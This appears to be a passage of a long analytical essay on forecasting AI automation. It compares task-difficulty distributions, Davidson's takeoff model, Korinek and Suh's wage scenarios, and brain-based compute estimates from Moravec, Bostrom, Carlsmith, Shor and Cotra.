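The formula gives a steady pace only around the middle of the distribution. Coverage grows fastest at 50%. It grows at 70% of that top speed when coverage is 20% or 80%, about a quarter at 5% or 95%, and only 7% at 1%. Someone who watches coverage rise from 1% to 20% sees the pace increase tenfold and could easily expect a sudden surge in coverage, although the pace is about to level off.

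The steady stretch lasts for decades only if the spread is wide. Raising coverage from 20% to 80% takes about 1.68 × *s* orders of magnitude more computing power. If computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year, this increase takes 34 years when *s* is 10, ten years when *s* is 3, and less than two years when *s* is 0.5. In all three cases the pace stays within 30% of its peak throughout, so steady automation can still be fast.

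The automation rate keeps rising even in the steady stretch, because machines take over a similar number of jobs each year while fewer remain. When *s* is 10, the rate is about 1.7% at 20% coverage, 4% at 50% and 7% at 80%. Workers who have moved into the remaining jobs would face a growing risk of displacement even while total coverage rose in an almost straight line.

### Two forecasts from the same 20%

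Suppose, with invented figures, that machines can do 20% of jobs today and computing power grows by half an order of magnitude a year. On the bell curve, 20% lies 0.842 standard deviations below the middle and 95% lies 1.645 above it. Reaching 95% therefore takes about 2.49 × *s* orders of magnitude more computing power, where *s* is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. That takes about 15 years if *s* is 3 and about 50 years if *s* is 10.

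| Years from today | Coverage if *s* = 3 | Coverage if *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.6% | 9% |
| −5 | 5% | 14% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 28% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% |
| 15 | 95% | 46% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A forecaster can't determine which column is right from today's coverage, because any spread fits a coverage of 20% given the right average threshold. That threshold has to be 2.5 orders of magnitude above today's computing power if *s* is 3, and 8.4 orders above it if *s* is 10.

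Past coverage would help show which spread is right, because ten years ago it would have been 9% with the wide spread and under 1% with the narrow one. A forecaster with coverage figures for two dates can calculate *s* by converting each figure into a position on the bell curve and dividing the growth in log computing power between the dates by the distance between the positions. Figures for a third date would give some indication of whether a bell curve fits.

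However, the answer is very sensitive to errors in the record. Suppose the spread is really 10, so that coverage five years ago was 14%, but the forecaster records that coverage as 10%. The calculated spread falls to 5.7, and the wait for 95% coverage falls from 50 years to 28. Weighting tasks by hours instead of wages can easily change a coverage figure by more than four percentage points.

The slow forecast also requires computing power to grow by a factor of about 10^25, so it is open to the kind of objection Xu and Shulman made to Hanson's survey. If growth in computing power stopped after 15 years, coverage in the wide case would stop at 46% unless better software lowered the thresholds.

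### Jobs clustered near human ability

A commenter on Hanson's post argued that people who expect sudden change usually have a better reason than exponential growth in hardware. They think most human jobs need broadly similar amounts of computing power. Perception and movement occupy a substantial part of the brain, and brains use so many of the body's resources that evolution would have shrunk them if much smaller ones worked as well. A job that makes full use of these abilities would therefore need a substantial fraction of a brain's computing power.

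If many jobs need between 5% and 100% of a brain's computing power, their thresholds span only about 1.3 orders of magnitude. Computing power growing at the rate in the example would pass them all in less than three years. The commenter gave at least a 20% chance that many jobs cluster like this, in which case a flurry of automation would last about a decade, allowing for slower growth. People who lost easier jobs would also move into the demanding ones, so even more people would be working in the cluster when machines reached it.

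Hanson answered that the requirements of real jobs vary widely. Jobs that need more than human ability don't get done, and others need much less, so he saw no clear reason why many should cluster right at the limit of what people can do. Another comment suggested that if making a job harder also tends to make it more useful, employers will push jobs towards that limit.

Hanson accepted that the distribution might combine a wide group of jobs with a narrow cluster near human ability. Displacement could then speed up suddenly as machines approached the cluster. But he guessed that most jobs don't use most of a brain and so belong to the wide group.

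Arithmetic partly supports his view. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose model of automation appears below, note that a computer needs one operation for a sum that takes a human brain the equivalent of billions. The share of the brain people use for a task is therefore a poor guide to the computing power a machine needs for it. This also weakens the cluster argument for many office tasks, but less so for perception and movement, which evolution has had far longer to make efficient.

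Past data may not reveal a cluster. Suppose half of all jobs have thresholds centred on today's computing power with a spread of 5 orders of magnitude, while the other half are centred six orders of magnitude higher with a spread of only 0.5. If computing power again grows by half an order of magnitude a year, coverage rises from 25% today to 35% after five years and 43% after ten, then jumps to 95% in the next four. A forecaster who fitted a single bell curve to the figures for today and year ten would get a spread of about 10 and expect the rise from 43% to 95% to take 36 years.

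These numbers are again invented, and they don't make a cluster any more likely. But they show that decades of steady automation are weak evidence against a cluster, because machines would progress steadily through the easier jobs whether or not one existed.

### Davidson's gap between a fifth of the tasks and all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) estimates the distance between two points on such a curve. He asks how much more computation it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. An AI counts as able to do a task only if organisations could profitably adapt to it within a year. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what he sees.

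Davidson measures computation as effective compute, which combines the number of FLOP (floating-point operations) used in training with the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms do the same job with half the FLOP, effective compute doubles. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, an AI would need about 10^32 training FLOP to do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 to do all of them. That gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

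Davidson calls his evidence weak, and the different kinds point in different directions:

- OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cover the distance from 20% of tasks to all of them, which gives a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
- People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. Extrapolated "heroically", as he puts it, a tenfold larger brain would add 120 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much training, so this suggests two orders.
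- Employers find it awkward to automate parts of a job. An AI may need to be almost good enough for the whole job before it is useful for a fifth of the work, which would make the gap smaller.
- Some tasks take months. If AI can learn the easiest 20% from examples lasting seconds but must practise the rest over months, the gap is more than five orders.

The brain comparison probably understates the gap. As Davidson notes, AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could automate a fifth of the work long before it matched anyone in general ability.

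On Hanson's curve, a gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 95% coverage corresponds to a spread of 1.6. Davidson's full range of one to eight orders corresponds to spreads of 0.4 to 3.2. Even his widest gap therefore gives a spread close to the one in the faster of the two invented forecasts, and far below 10. The comparison is rough because he counts better algorithms as additional computation and his gap covers only cognitive tasks.

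### How automation speeds itself up

To turn the gap into years, Davidson first assumes that AI doesn't help with its own development. Effective compute then grows by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. A more detailed model that includes other bottlenecks gives an estimate of about 12 years, but when AI also helps with research, chip design and the wider economy, the estimate falls to about five. In 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions, the median time was three years, and the median date by which AI could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043.

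AI speeds up research in this model partly because it lets people concentrate on fewer tasks. If AI does half of the research tasks at least as well as people did, they can put twice as much effort into the other half, and research output at least doubles. Computing power then accelerates along Hanson's scale as AI can do a larger share of tasks, so automation accelerates even if the thresholds are evenly distributed.

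In Davidson's model, a larger gap brings full automation *sooner* if the computation needed for all cognitive tasks stays the same. With a larger gap, AI can do 20% of tasks with less computation, so it starts to help researchers earlier. The earlier invented example gave the opposite result because it fixed today's coverage at 20%, so a wider spread moved full automation further away.

Davidson adjusted the simulation results for things the model leaves out, such as slow deployment and sudden jumps in ability. He kept a median of three years for going from 20% to 100% of tasks, but gave a 10% chance that it takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years.

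Later users of the model got different dates by changing its inputs. One update put full automation around 2030, assuming that AI already did a small share of research tasks and that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive version. At twelvefold growth, effective compute increases by four orders of magnitude in less than four years, even without help from AI. A critic who edited the model's code also found that small changes to the assumed distribution of tasks substantially changed its dates.

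More recent models still have to assume some distribution of task difficulty. *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in AI to economic growth, uses straight-line segments to relate the share of tasks that AI can automate to the logarithm of effective compute. Within a segment, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do essentially everything. This is simpler than a bell curve, but it depends on a guess about how much computation the last task requires.

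Economists also disagree about how much automated research speeds up progress. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, find that AI's contribution to research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because physical tasks still slow research down. They call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work an empirical estimate of when such acceleration sustains itself.

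### Tasks with and without an upper limit

Hanson remarks that jobs beyond human ability don't get done, but this conflicts with his lognormal curve. The curve has no maximum difficulty, so coverage never quite reaches 100%. If the hardest human job has a finite threshold, the curve should end there, and machines that pass it can do every job people do.

Korinek and Suh (2024) examine both possibilities in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks that differ in complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs. In their model, the maximum complexity that machines can handle grows exponentially, as computing power has.

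Korinek and Suh's tasks are much smaller than those on ordinary lists of job tasks. Teaching economics, for example, breaks down into recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and many other steps. They argue that new kinds of work only recombine such steps, so the list doesn't grow when new jobs appear. This avoids the problem that most current US employment is in tasks added since 1940, but nobody has written such a list, so nobody can measure how much of it machines can do.

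In the version without an upper limit on task complexity, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, so there are always harder tasks. Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year but never automate all of them. In the version with a limit, which Korinek and Suh justify by the finite computing capacity of the human brain, tasks are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of complexity. Machines then gain the same number of percentage points each year until they reach 100%. The constant-share and equal-points curves thus correspond to different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed.

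Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all of which start with 61% of tasks already automated.

| Scenario | What happens to the remaining tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out in five years | Collapse after about three years |
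| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

Korinek and Suh's dates for full automation are assumptions taken from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Their simulations show what would happen to wages if he were right.

Wages depend on whether labour remains scarce. Production needs every task, so while machines are plentiful and some tasks still require people, human work limits output and is well paid. Further automation then pushes wages up by raising output, but pushes them down by crowding workers into fewer tasks. Labour stops being scarce once coverage, the share of tasks machines can do, is high enough that coverage/(1 − coverage) equals capital per worker. This assumes that one unit of capital does the same work as one unit of labour in any automated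 task. With the simulations' initial capital stock, this happens at 82% coverage. Investment in more machines delays it.

After full automation, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. Under the simulations' parameters, the wage falls by almost two-thirds, from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, while the economy grows by 18% a year.

An endless supply of harder tasks doesn't guarantee rising wages either. With these parameters, wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, because people can't build up capital fast enough to keep labour scarce. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Korinek and Suh accordingly say that rising wages depend on slow enough automation, and don't mention the thickness of the tail. They also find that if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals, labour eventually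 stops being scarce whatever the distribution of tasks.

Whether task difficulty has an upper limit strongly affects wages, but it is very hard to tell from early data. In the baseline AGI scenario, which has a limit, machines gain about two percentage points a year, which at the start is 5% of the remaining tasks. Suppose that without a limit, machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks every year. After five years, machines can do 71% of tasks with a limit and 69% or 70% without one. With a limit, wages then collapse before year 20, while without one the formula gives long-run wage growth of 10% a year.

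People can also create an endless tail of unautomated tasks by choice. Korinek and Suh suggest that society may reserve some work for humans, such as that of priests and judges, even when machines could do it. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep labour scarce and wages rising after full automation becomes technically possible.

Readers can easily lose sight of these assumptions when others reuse the results. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose influence as AI takes over their work. Its only chart, as Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, is based on the baseline AGI scenario. The collapse in that chart depends on an upper limit to the complexity of human tasks.

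Korinek's 2026 paper with Jones and colleagues takes different paths of AI progress to 2030 as given, rather than deriving the share of tasks machines can do from a distribution of difficulty. It works out the economic effects of each path but doesn't assign the paths probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, but wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because AI makes the economy richer while construction workers, electricians and others still do the physical tasks. The paper stops at 2030 largely because it doesn't allow for rapid advances in robotics, which could let machines do those tasks too.

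## Comparing machines with insects and other animals

The models of task difficulty depend on how much computing power the hardest human tasks need, which nobody has measured. Some researchers estimate it from brains. They compare computers with animals' nervous systems, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI researchers' computers have about as much computing power as an insect's nervous system.
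2. The programs on those computers behave about as intelligently as an insect.
3. Ability therefore depends mainly on computing power.
4. So machines should reach human ability at about the time that computers match the human brain.

If this is right, slow progress so far is compatible with an early date for human-level AI. AI researchers needed decades to reach the level of an insect, and at that pace reaching human level could take centuries. But if computing power keeps growing exponentially, it may pass the level of a rat, a monkey and a human within a few more decades. Researchers have made this comparison since at least the 1980s, though they disagree about when machines reached insect level.

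### Moravec's conversion from retinas to computers

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec judged laboratory computers roughly equal in power to insect nervous systems. He thought the best machines had minds more like an insect's than a human's, but he still expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038.

A decade later, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out a fuller calculation. He started from the retina, because scientists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do similar work. The human retina reports edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's job takes

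100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec's estimate for the human brain is 100 trillion instructions a second, or 1,000 for each of its 100 billion neurons. At that rate, a housefly with 100,000 neurons matches a computer running at 100 million instructions per second (MIPS), about the speed of the one in Navlab, a self-driving van that could follow roads. Moravec later put a rat's brain at about 50,000 MIPS. He called the extrapolation risky but knew of nothing better.

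He also argued that machine vision had improved in step with computing power. Programs could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complicated grey patch at 10 MIPS (as a smart bomb does), and a road at 100 MIPS. He expected 10,000 MIPS to be enough to find objects in clutter, because programs could already do it at 10 MIPS in about an hour.

Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the result as support. The support is weak, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as easy to explain.

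To turn the estimate into a date, Moravec asked when a machine with 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, since nobody would spend millions of dollars on a machine to replace one person. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every year, and he expected such machines before 2030. He thought computers would match people at everything, including movement and social skills, within about half a century.

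### The thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec knew that many experienced researchers looked at the same record and scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades. Computers had barely matched insects in half a century, so these researchers thought a few centuries more believable. Hanson later got a similar figure from his survey.

Moravec replied that most of that half-century shouldn't count. Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS throughout. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, attributes this to falling spending per machine. AI researchers had access to $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. The price of their machines fell as fast as the price of computing, so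 the machines gained no power. Once researchers were using personal computers, spending per machine couldn't fall much further, so power rose to 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997. Programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

On this account, an average over fifty years combines a long stall with a few years of rapid growth, so it is a poor guide to the next fifty. AI Impacts offered a similar explanation for the veterans' long forecasts.

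In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Moravec's article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI. But he argued that if progress really depended on the power of each researcher's computer, funders could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

Moravec answered with a small model in which a computer starts at 100 MIPS and doubles in power every year, reaching 100 million MIPS in about year 20. If funders keep only ten of a thousand researchers and give each a machine costing $10 million a year, those ten have that much power by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because research involves so much trial and error and luck. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still thought computing power determined the pace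 of progress in the conditions of 1998.

Hanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Moravec took his examples (chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting) from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and progress there had been slow. Moravec replied that most human skill is unconscious and requires both fast computers and terabytes of knowledge, but this doesn't explain why the knowledge should become available at the same time as the computers.

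Later events mostly favour Moravec on this point. Language models get their knowledge by training on huge amounts of human writing, so computing power turned out to limit progress on many of the knowledge problems too. Hanson's later view that better algorithms depend on better hardware is also closer to Moravec's position than to his own 1998 objection.

### How much computing power a brain is worth

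Anders Sandberg, another commentator on the paper, doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain, because the retina is thin, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also questioned scaling by volume, since the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neuron count would give 1 million to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but the correction lowers it.) Moravec defended volume by arguing that one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two small ones, so evolution should favour getting the most computation from each unit of volume.

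Sandberg then made a separate estimate from the signals that pass between small columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. In the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that human-like performance would take at least 10^14 operations a second, and thought it might take 10^17. More recently, Joseph Carlsmith wrote in a report for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21.

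| Estimate for the human brain | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Moravec: retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Bostrom: minimum and possible requirement | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 10^15 |
| Sandberg: signals between columns of the cortex | 10^16 |

Computing power that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, so the difference between Bostrom's two figures equals about a decade of growth. At the slower price trend that Xu and Shulman used, a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, it equals 23 years of growth.

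If an instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, Moravec's hardware forecast did well. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a single chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14 FLOP a second. That matches Moravec's figure for the brain, at ten times his target price but a decade before his target date. The largest supercomputer Carlsmith mentioned, the billion-dollar Fugaku, exceeded even Bostrom's upper figure. But in 2020 nobody had built a machine with a person's full range of abilities. Carlsmith warned that creating and training such a system is much harder than building a computer that could run it.

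Whether one scales by volume or by number of neurons also changes the estimate of an insect's computing power. The retina does its 1,000 MIPS with about 100 million neurons, or 10 instructions a second per neuron. A housefly would have only 1 MIPS at that rate, but 100 MIPS at Moravec's whole-brain rate. Moravec himself rated the fly at 100 MIPS, but called 1 MIPS insect brainpower when he described the long stall. An AI program from 1970 and one from 1997 could therefore both be rated equal to a fly.

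### Insect-level in four different decades

Bostrom dated the arrival of insect-level machine intelligence much earlier than Moravec did. In his 1998 paper, he wrote that computers in the 1970s had computing power comparable to that of insects and "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". He used this to argue that early AI had failed because the hardware was too weak.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks based a research programme on the comparison in the 1990s. He planned to build robots that matched insects and use them as a starting point for human-like ones. His main test seems to have been whether a robot with several legs could walk and get around obstacles. Brooks claimed only that his robots had important parts of an insect's intelligence or fell just short of it. He evidently thought this was close enough, because he moved on to human-like robots.

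The claim was common again in the late 2010s, this time about programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. People who made it usually added that computers had just reached the power of an insect's brain and concluded that human-level AI might come soon.

In an online discussion in 2021, one forecaster objected that intelligent people had formed this impression of very different machines over several decades. He thought people could easily see an insect's intelligence in a machine if they expected to, especially if they focused on what the machine could already do and knew little about insects. Nobody had defined the claim precisely or checked it in much detail.

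The growth in computing power strengthens this objection. An AI program of the 1970s ran at about 1 MIPS, while the $10,000 chip that Carlsmith described could do the equivalent of 100 million MIPS. On Moravec's scale, a fly and a human differ by a factor of only a million. If programs on both machines were at insect level, computing power could have grown by more than that factor without raising AI above insect level. The later programs probably used only part of such a chip, but even a thousandth of it would be 100,000 times what researchers had in the 1970s.

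Another forecaster replied that the phrase had often just meant "pretty dumb". Bostrom gave no evidence about what the programs of the 1970s could do before moving on to another subject. The methods Bostrom was discussing needed far more training than anyone could give them at the time, so they couldn't plausibly have matched an insect. The forecaster thought Moravec had sometimes meant particular behaviours, such as flying towards a light. He also pointed out that the underlying bet had turned out well, since Bostrom had blamed the failures of early AI on small computers and was cautiously optimistic about neural networks shortly before they succeeded.

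The first forecaster accepted that Bostrom may have been joking, but not that Moravec or Brooks had been. The second admitted that he based his belief in insect-level robots, at least in simulation, on a very rough comparison of how insects and simulated robots move. He knew about insects from online videos and some book chapters.

Bostrom deserves the credit for his prediction about hardware, but the reply doesn't support the argument from insects. If "insect-level" only meant that programs were bad at most things, then nobody had observed a match between computing power and behaviour, and there was no evidence for step 3. The later success of neural networks is much better evidence that computing power matters, and forecasters can use it without mentioning insects.

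### Bees against an image classifier

Eleni Shor tried to test the comparison in 2021, as an intern at Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a brain-based forecast there, had claimed that computer vision programs were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Shor looked for a task that researchers had given to both bees and programs.

She chose an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. It then chose among four pictures, one of which led to sugar water. In training, the correct picture was identical to the sample, but in the hardest tests it was a different picture of the same kind of thing, so the bee had to match categories, which nobody had trained it to do. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time,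 compared with 25% for guessing.

Shor compared the bees with an image classifier that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. After seeing one example from each of five categories, it classified new pictures correctly 72.8% of the time. She estimated that the bees' 60% accuracy with four choices corresponds to about 55% with five. The best classifiers scored around 90% on the same test, but she picked the one closest to the bees so that she could compare computation at similar levels of performance.

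The classifier needed about 2 × 10^7 FLOP for each picture. For the bee, Shor used Carlsmith's estimates of how much computation a human neuron and synapse (a connection between neurons) perform. Under those estimates, a bee's brain, with a million neurons and a billion synapses, performs about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP a second. She assumed that a third of the brain works on the task for five seconds, which gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP. The bee therefore used about a thousand times as much computation as the classifier.

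Much of this is guesswork. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long a bee took to choose, so Shor picked the five seconds somewhat arbitrarily, and Carlsmith's figures are uncertain by about two orders of magnitude. The pictures were also hard to see from where the bees made their choice. Shor estimated that each one looked to a bee like a 20-by-20-pixel image. The bees got only about 60% right even when they had to find an identical picture, so poor eyesight may explain most of their errors. On the other hand, the experimenters rewarded correct choices during the tests, so the bees may have learned a little from them.

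The comparison is also unfair to the bee because Lee and colleagues built their model for this one task, while a bee uses its brain for everything it does. In the comments on Shor's *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* (2021), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that bees also use their eyes to judge distance and detect movement. He added that a bee might know the right answer but sometimes want to go somewhere else. He thought a broadly capable AI would have a smaller advantage over a human brain than the classifier had over the bee, perhaps a factor of 20 instead of 1,000.

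Shor concluded that the evidence broadly supported comparisons with brains, because a thousandfold difference is not large given the uncertainties. When she put that difference into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's) moved from about 2050 to about 2035, but she advised readers to move it only to 2045.

Her figures also suggest a problem with step 3. At 2 × 10^7 FLOP a picture, one of Moravec's 100-MIPS computers from 1997 could have run the classifier in about a fifth of a second, if it had enough memory. Computers were therefore fast enough for bee-like vision two decades before Lee and colleagues published their model, but researchers in 1997 lacked the method and the computation needed to train the classifier. A forecaster who asks only when a computer will be fast enough to run a human-level AI may be leaving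 out the harder part, which is developing and training it.

### How far along the scale an insect is

A fly has about 10^5 neurons, a bee about 10^6 and a human about 10^11. If AI took seventy years to reach the level of a fly and progress is proportional to the number of neurons, machines are one millionth of the way to the level of a human. Hanson's formula then gives another 70 million years.

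On a logarithmic scale that starts at one neuron, the fly is five elevenths of the way to a human, and the same formula gives 84 more years. The bee is six elevenths of the way, which gives 58 years. However, there is no good reason to start at one neuron. If the scale starts at 1,000 neurons, equivalent by Moravec's conversion to the 1-MIPS computers of early AI, the fly is only a quarter of the way and the formula gives 210 more years.

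A safer method is to ignore the fraction covered and divide the remaining orders of magnitude by the growth rate of computing power. Six orders remain if the count starts from the fly, and five if it starts from the bee.

| Growth in computing power | Years from fly to human | Years from bee to human |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 7.7 years | 46 | 39 |
| Doubling every year | 20 | 17 |
| Tenfold every two years | 12 | 10 |

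This is how the comparison shortens the forecast from centuries to decades, but the date depends on when machines are taken to have matched the insect. At the slowest rate in the table, machines that matched a fly in 1975 would reach human level in 2021, while machines that matched it in 1998 would do so in 2044. Each year of disagreement about when machines matched the insect therefore moves the forecast by a year.

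The table also covers only the computation needed to run a machine. By the rule of thumb that Davidson used, a model ten times as large needs about 100 times as much computation to train. A gap of five orders of magnitude in size therefore means a gap of ten in training computation, so all the waits double if training computation grows at the rates in the table.

Equal steps on this scale may not bring equal gains in ability either. Chimpanzees are within one order of magnitude of humans, as in Xu and Shulman's example, yet they can't do most of the tasks on any list of human work.

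### Machines that prove theorems and drop cups

In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which by Moravec's conversion had half the computing power of a housefly.

Computers in 1996 could prove theorems, which no insect can do, but they could not fly around a room and land on an object as insects do, so it is unclear what "insect-level" would mean as an overall rating. The problem has grown as language models have advanced much further than robots. Judged by their writing, machines passed every nonhuman animal some time ago, but judged by how well they handle objects such as cups, they may still be behind rats.

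Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He argued that people find walking easy and arithmetic hard because their ancestors needed to walk for a very long time, while nobody needed arithmetic until recently. So he expected machines to prove theorems long before they could tidy a room.

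The landscape predicts today's uneven abilities better than the scale of animals does, and the two are hard to reconcile. The landscape puts movement on a peak, yet on the scale of animals even an insect can do it. A robot that matched a fly's movement would already be very useful, and Moravec estimated that the hardware to control one has existed since the 1990s. The conflict therefore remains even if, as he could answer, human movement needs far more computation than an insect's.

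His own forecasts for robots went wrong at this point. He predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people, with minds in many ways like a lizard's, able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. By 2040 he expected a freely moving machine with a human's intellectual abilities. Computing power has grown roughly as fast as he predicted, but according to Erdil, robots still can't fold laundry at human speed.

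People disagree about larger animals for the same reason. One participant in a later online discussion was 80% confident that a network wouldn't outperform a cat or a raven at vision in a test that allowed for the animal's flexibility. Another replied that networks already match the human visual cortex at recognising images, and that language models match the brain's language areas in most respects. They were judging different things, since recognising a cat in a photograph is much easier than catching a mouse by sight.

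Copying an insect's brain in a computer would avoid some of these arguments about what to measure. A commenter on the bee study cited an estimate that this might be possible for a fruit fly, with nearly full accuracy, in about 20 years, or around 2041. By that standard, machines haven't matched insects yet. But the standard may be a poor guide to human-level AI, because companies have little reason to pay for a simulated fly, and one could easily arrive after machines that do most human work.

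### Cotra's forecast from brains

Cotra's 2020 report is the most thorough forecast of this kind, and it deals with training directly. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* explains how she converted a brain into a training run. Her central estimate was that a transformative AI would use about 10^16 FLOP a second. If each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) accounts for about ten of these, the network has 10^15 parameters, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. From the record of past projects, she estimated that training it would take

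*H* × 10^30 FLOP,

where *H* is the "horizon", the time the system has to wait to find out how well it did. This is about a second for somebody playing a slot machine and perhaps ten years for somebody starting a company. If *H* is measured in seconds, the requirement ranges from 10^30 to about 3 × 10^38 FLOP.

Cotra combined several such estimates, which she called anchors, in a weighted average. One anchor was the total computation done by all animal brains over the history of evolution, about 10^45 FLOP, nearly all of which she attributed to nematode worms. She then projected how fast spending on AI, the price of computing and the quality of algorithms would improve, and got a median date of around 2050.

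Her forecast now looks too late to most people in the field. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes this mainly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and later Davidson, expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient every year, but according to the research group Epoch, the actual figure was about three times. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected.

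Alexander describes the whole distance as about twelve orders of magnitude, so simple division shows how much each error matters. From 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that distance by about 2042, and 10.7-fold covers it by about 2032. Correcting only the estimate for algorithms gives about 2033, while correcting only the estimate for growth in computing power gives about 2038. These dates are rougher than the model's own results but similar to them. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, he got 2030.

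Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress than this, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test. But later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

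One critic suspects that social pressure had more to do with it, and that if Cotra had assumed algorithms were improving faster, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. In 2022, when she moved her median to 2040, she listed about five reasons, and none of them was simply that algorithms were improving faster. The defence is that she had almost no evidence on algorithms to choose from when she wrote the report.

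Forecasters also disagree about the brain estimates themselves. Alexander thinks they held up well, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date by itself. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that estimating the computation AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo has praised her model but replaced its brain-based estimates with his own.

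Nobody can settle this until somebody builds a human-level AI. Alexander notes that the corrected date of 2030 matches what forecasters now expect, but this is weak confirmation because the forecasters saw the same progress that the corrections are based on. The brain estimate matters less when effective compute grows quickly. An error of three orders of magnitude in the estimate moves the date by more than five years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but by only about three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

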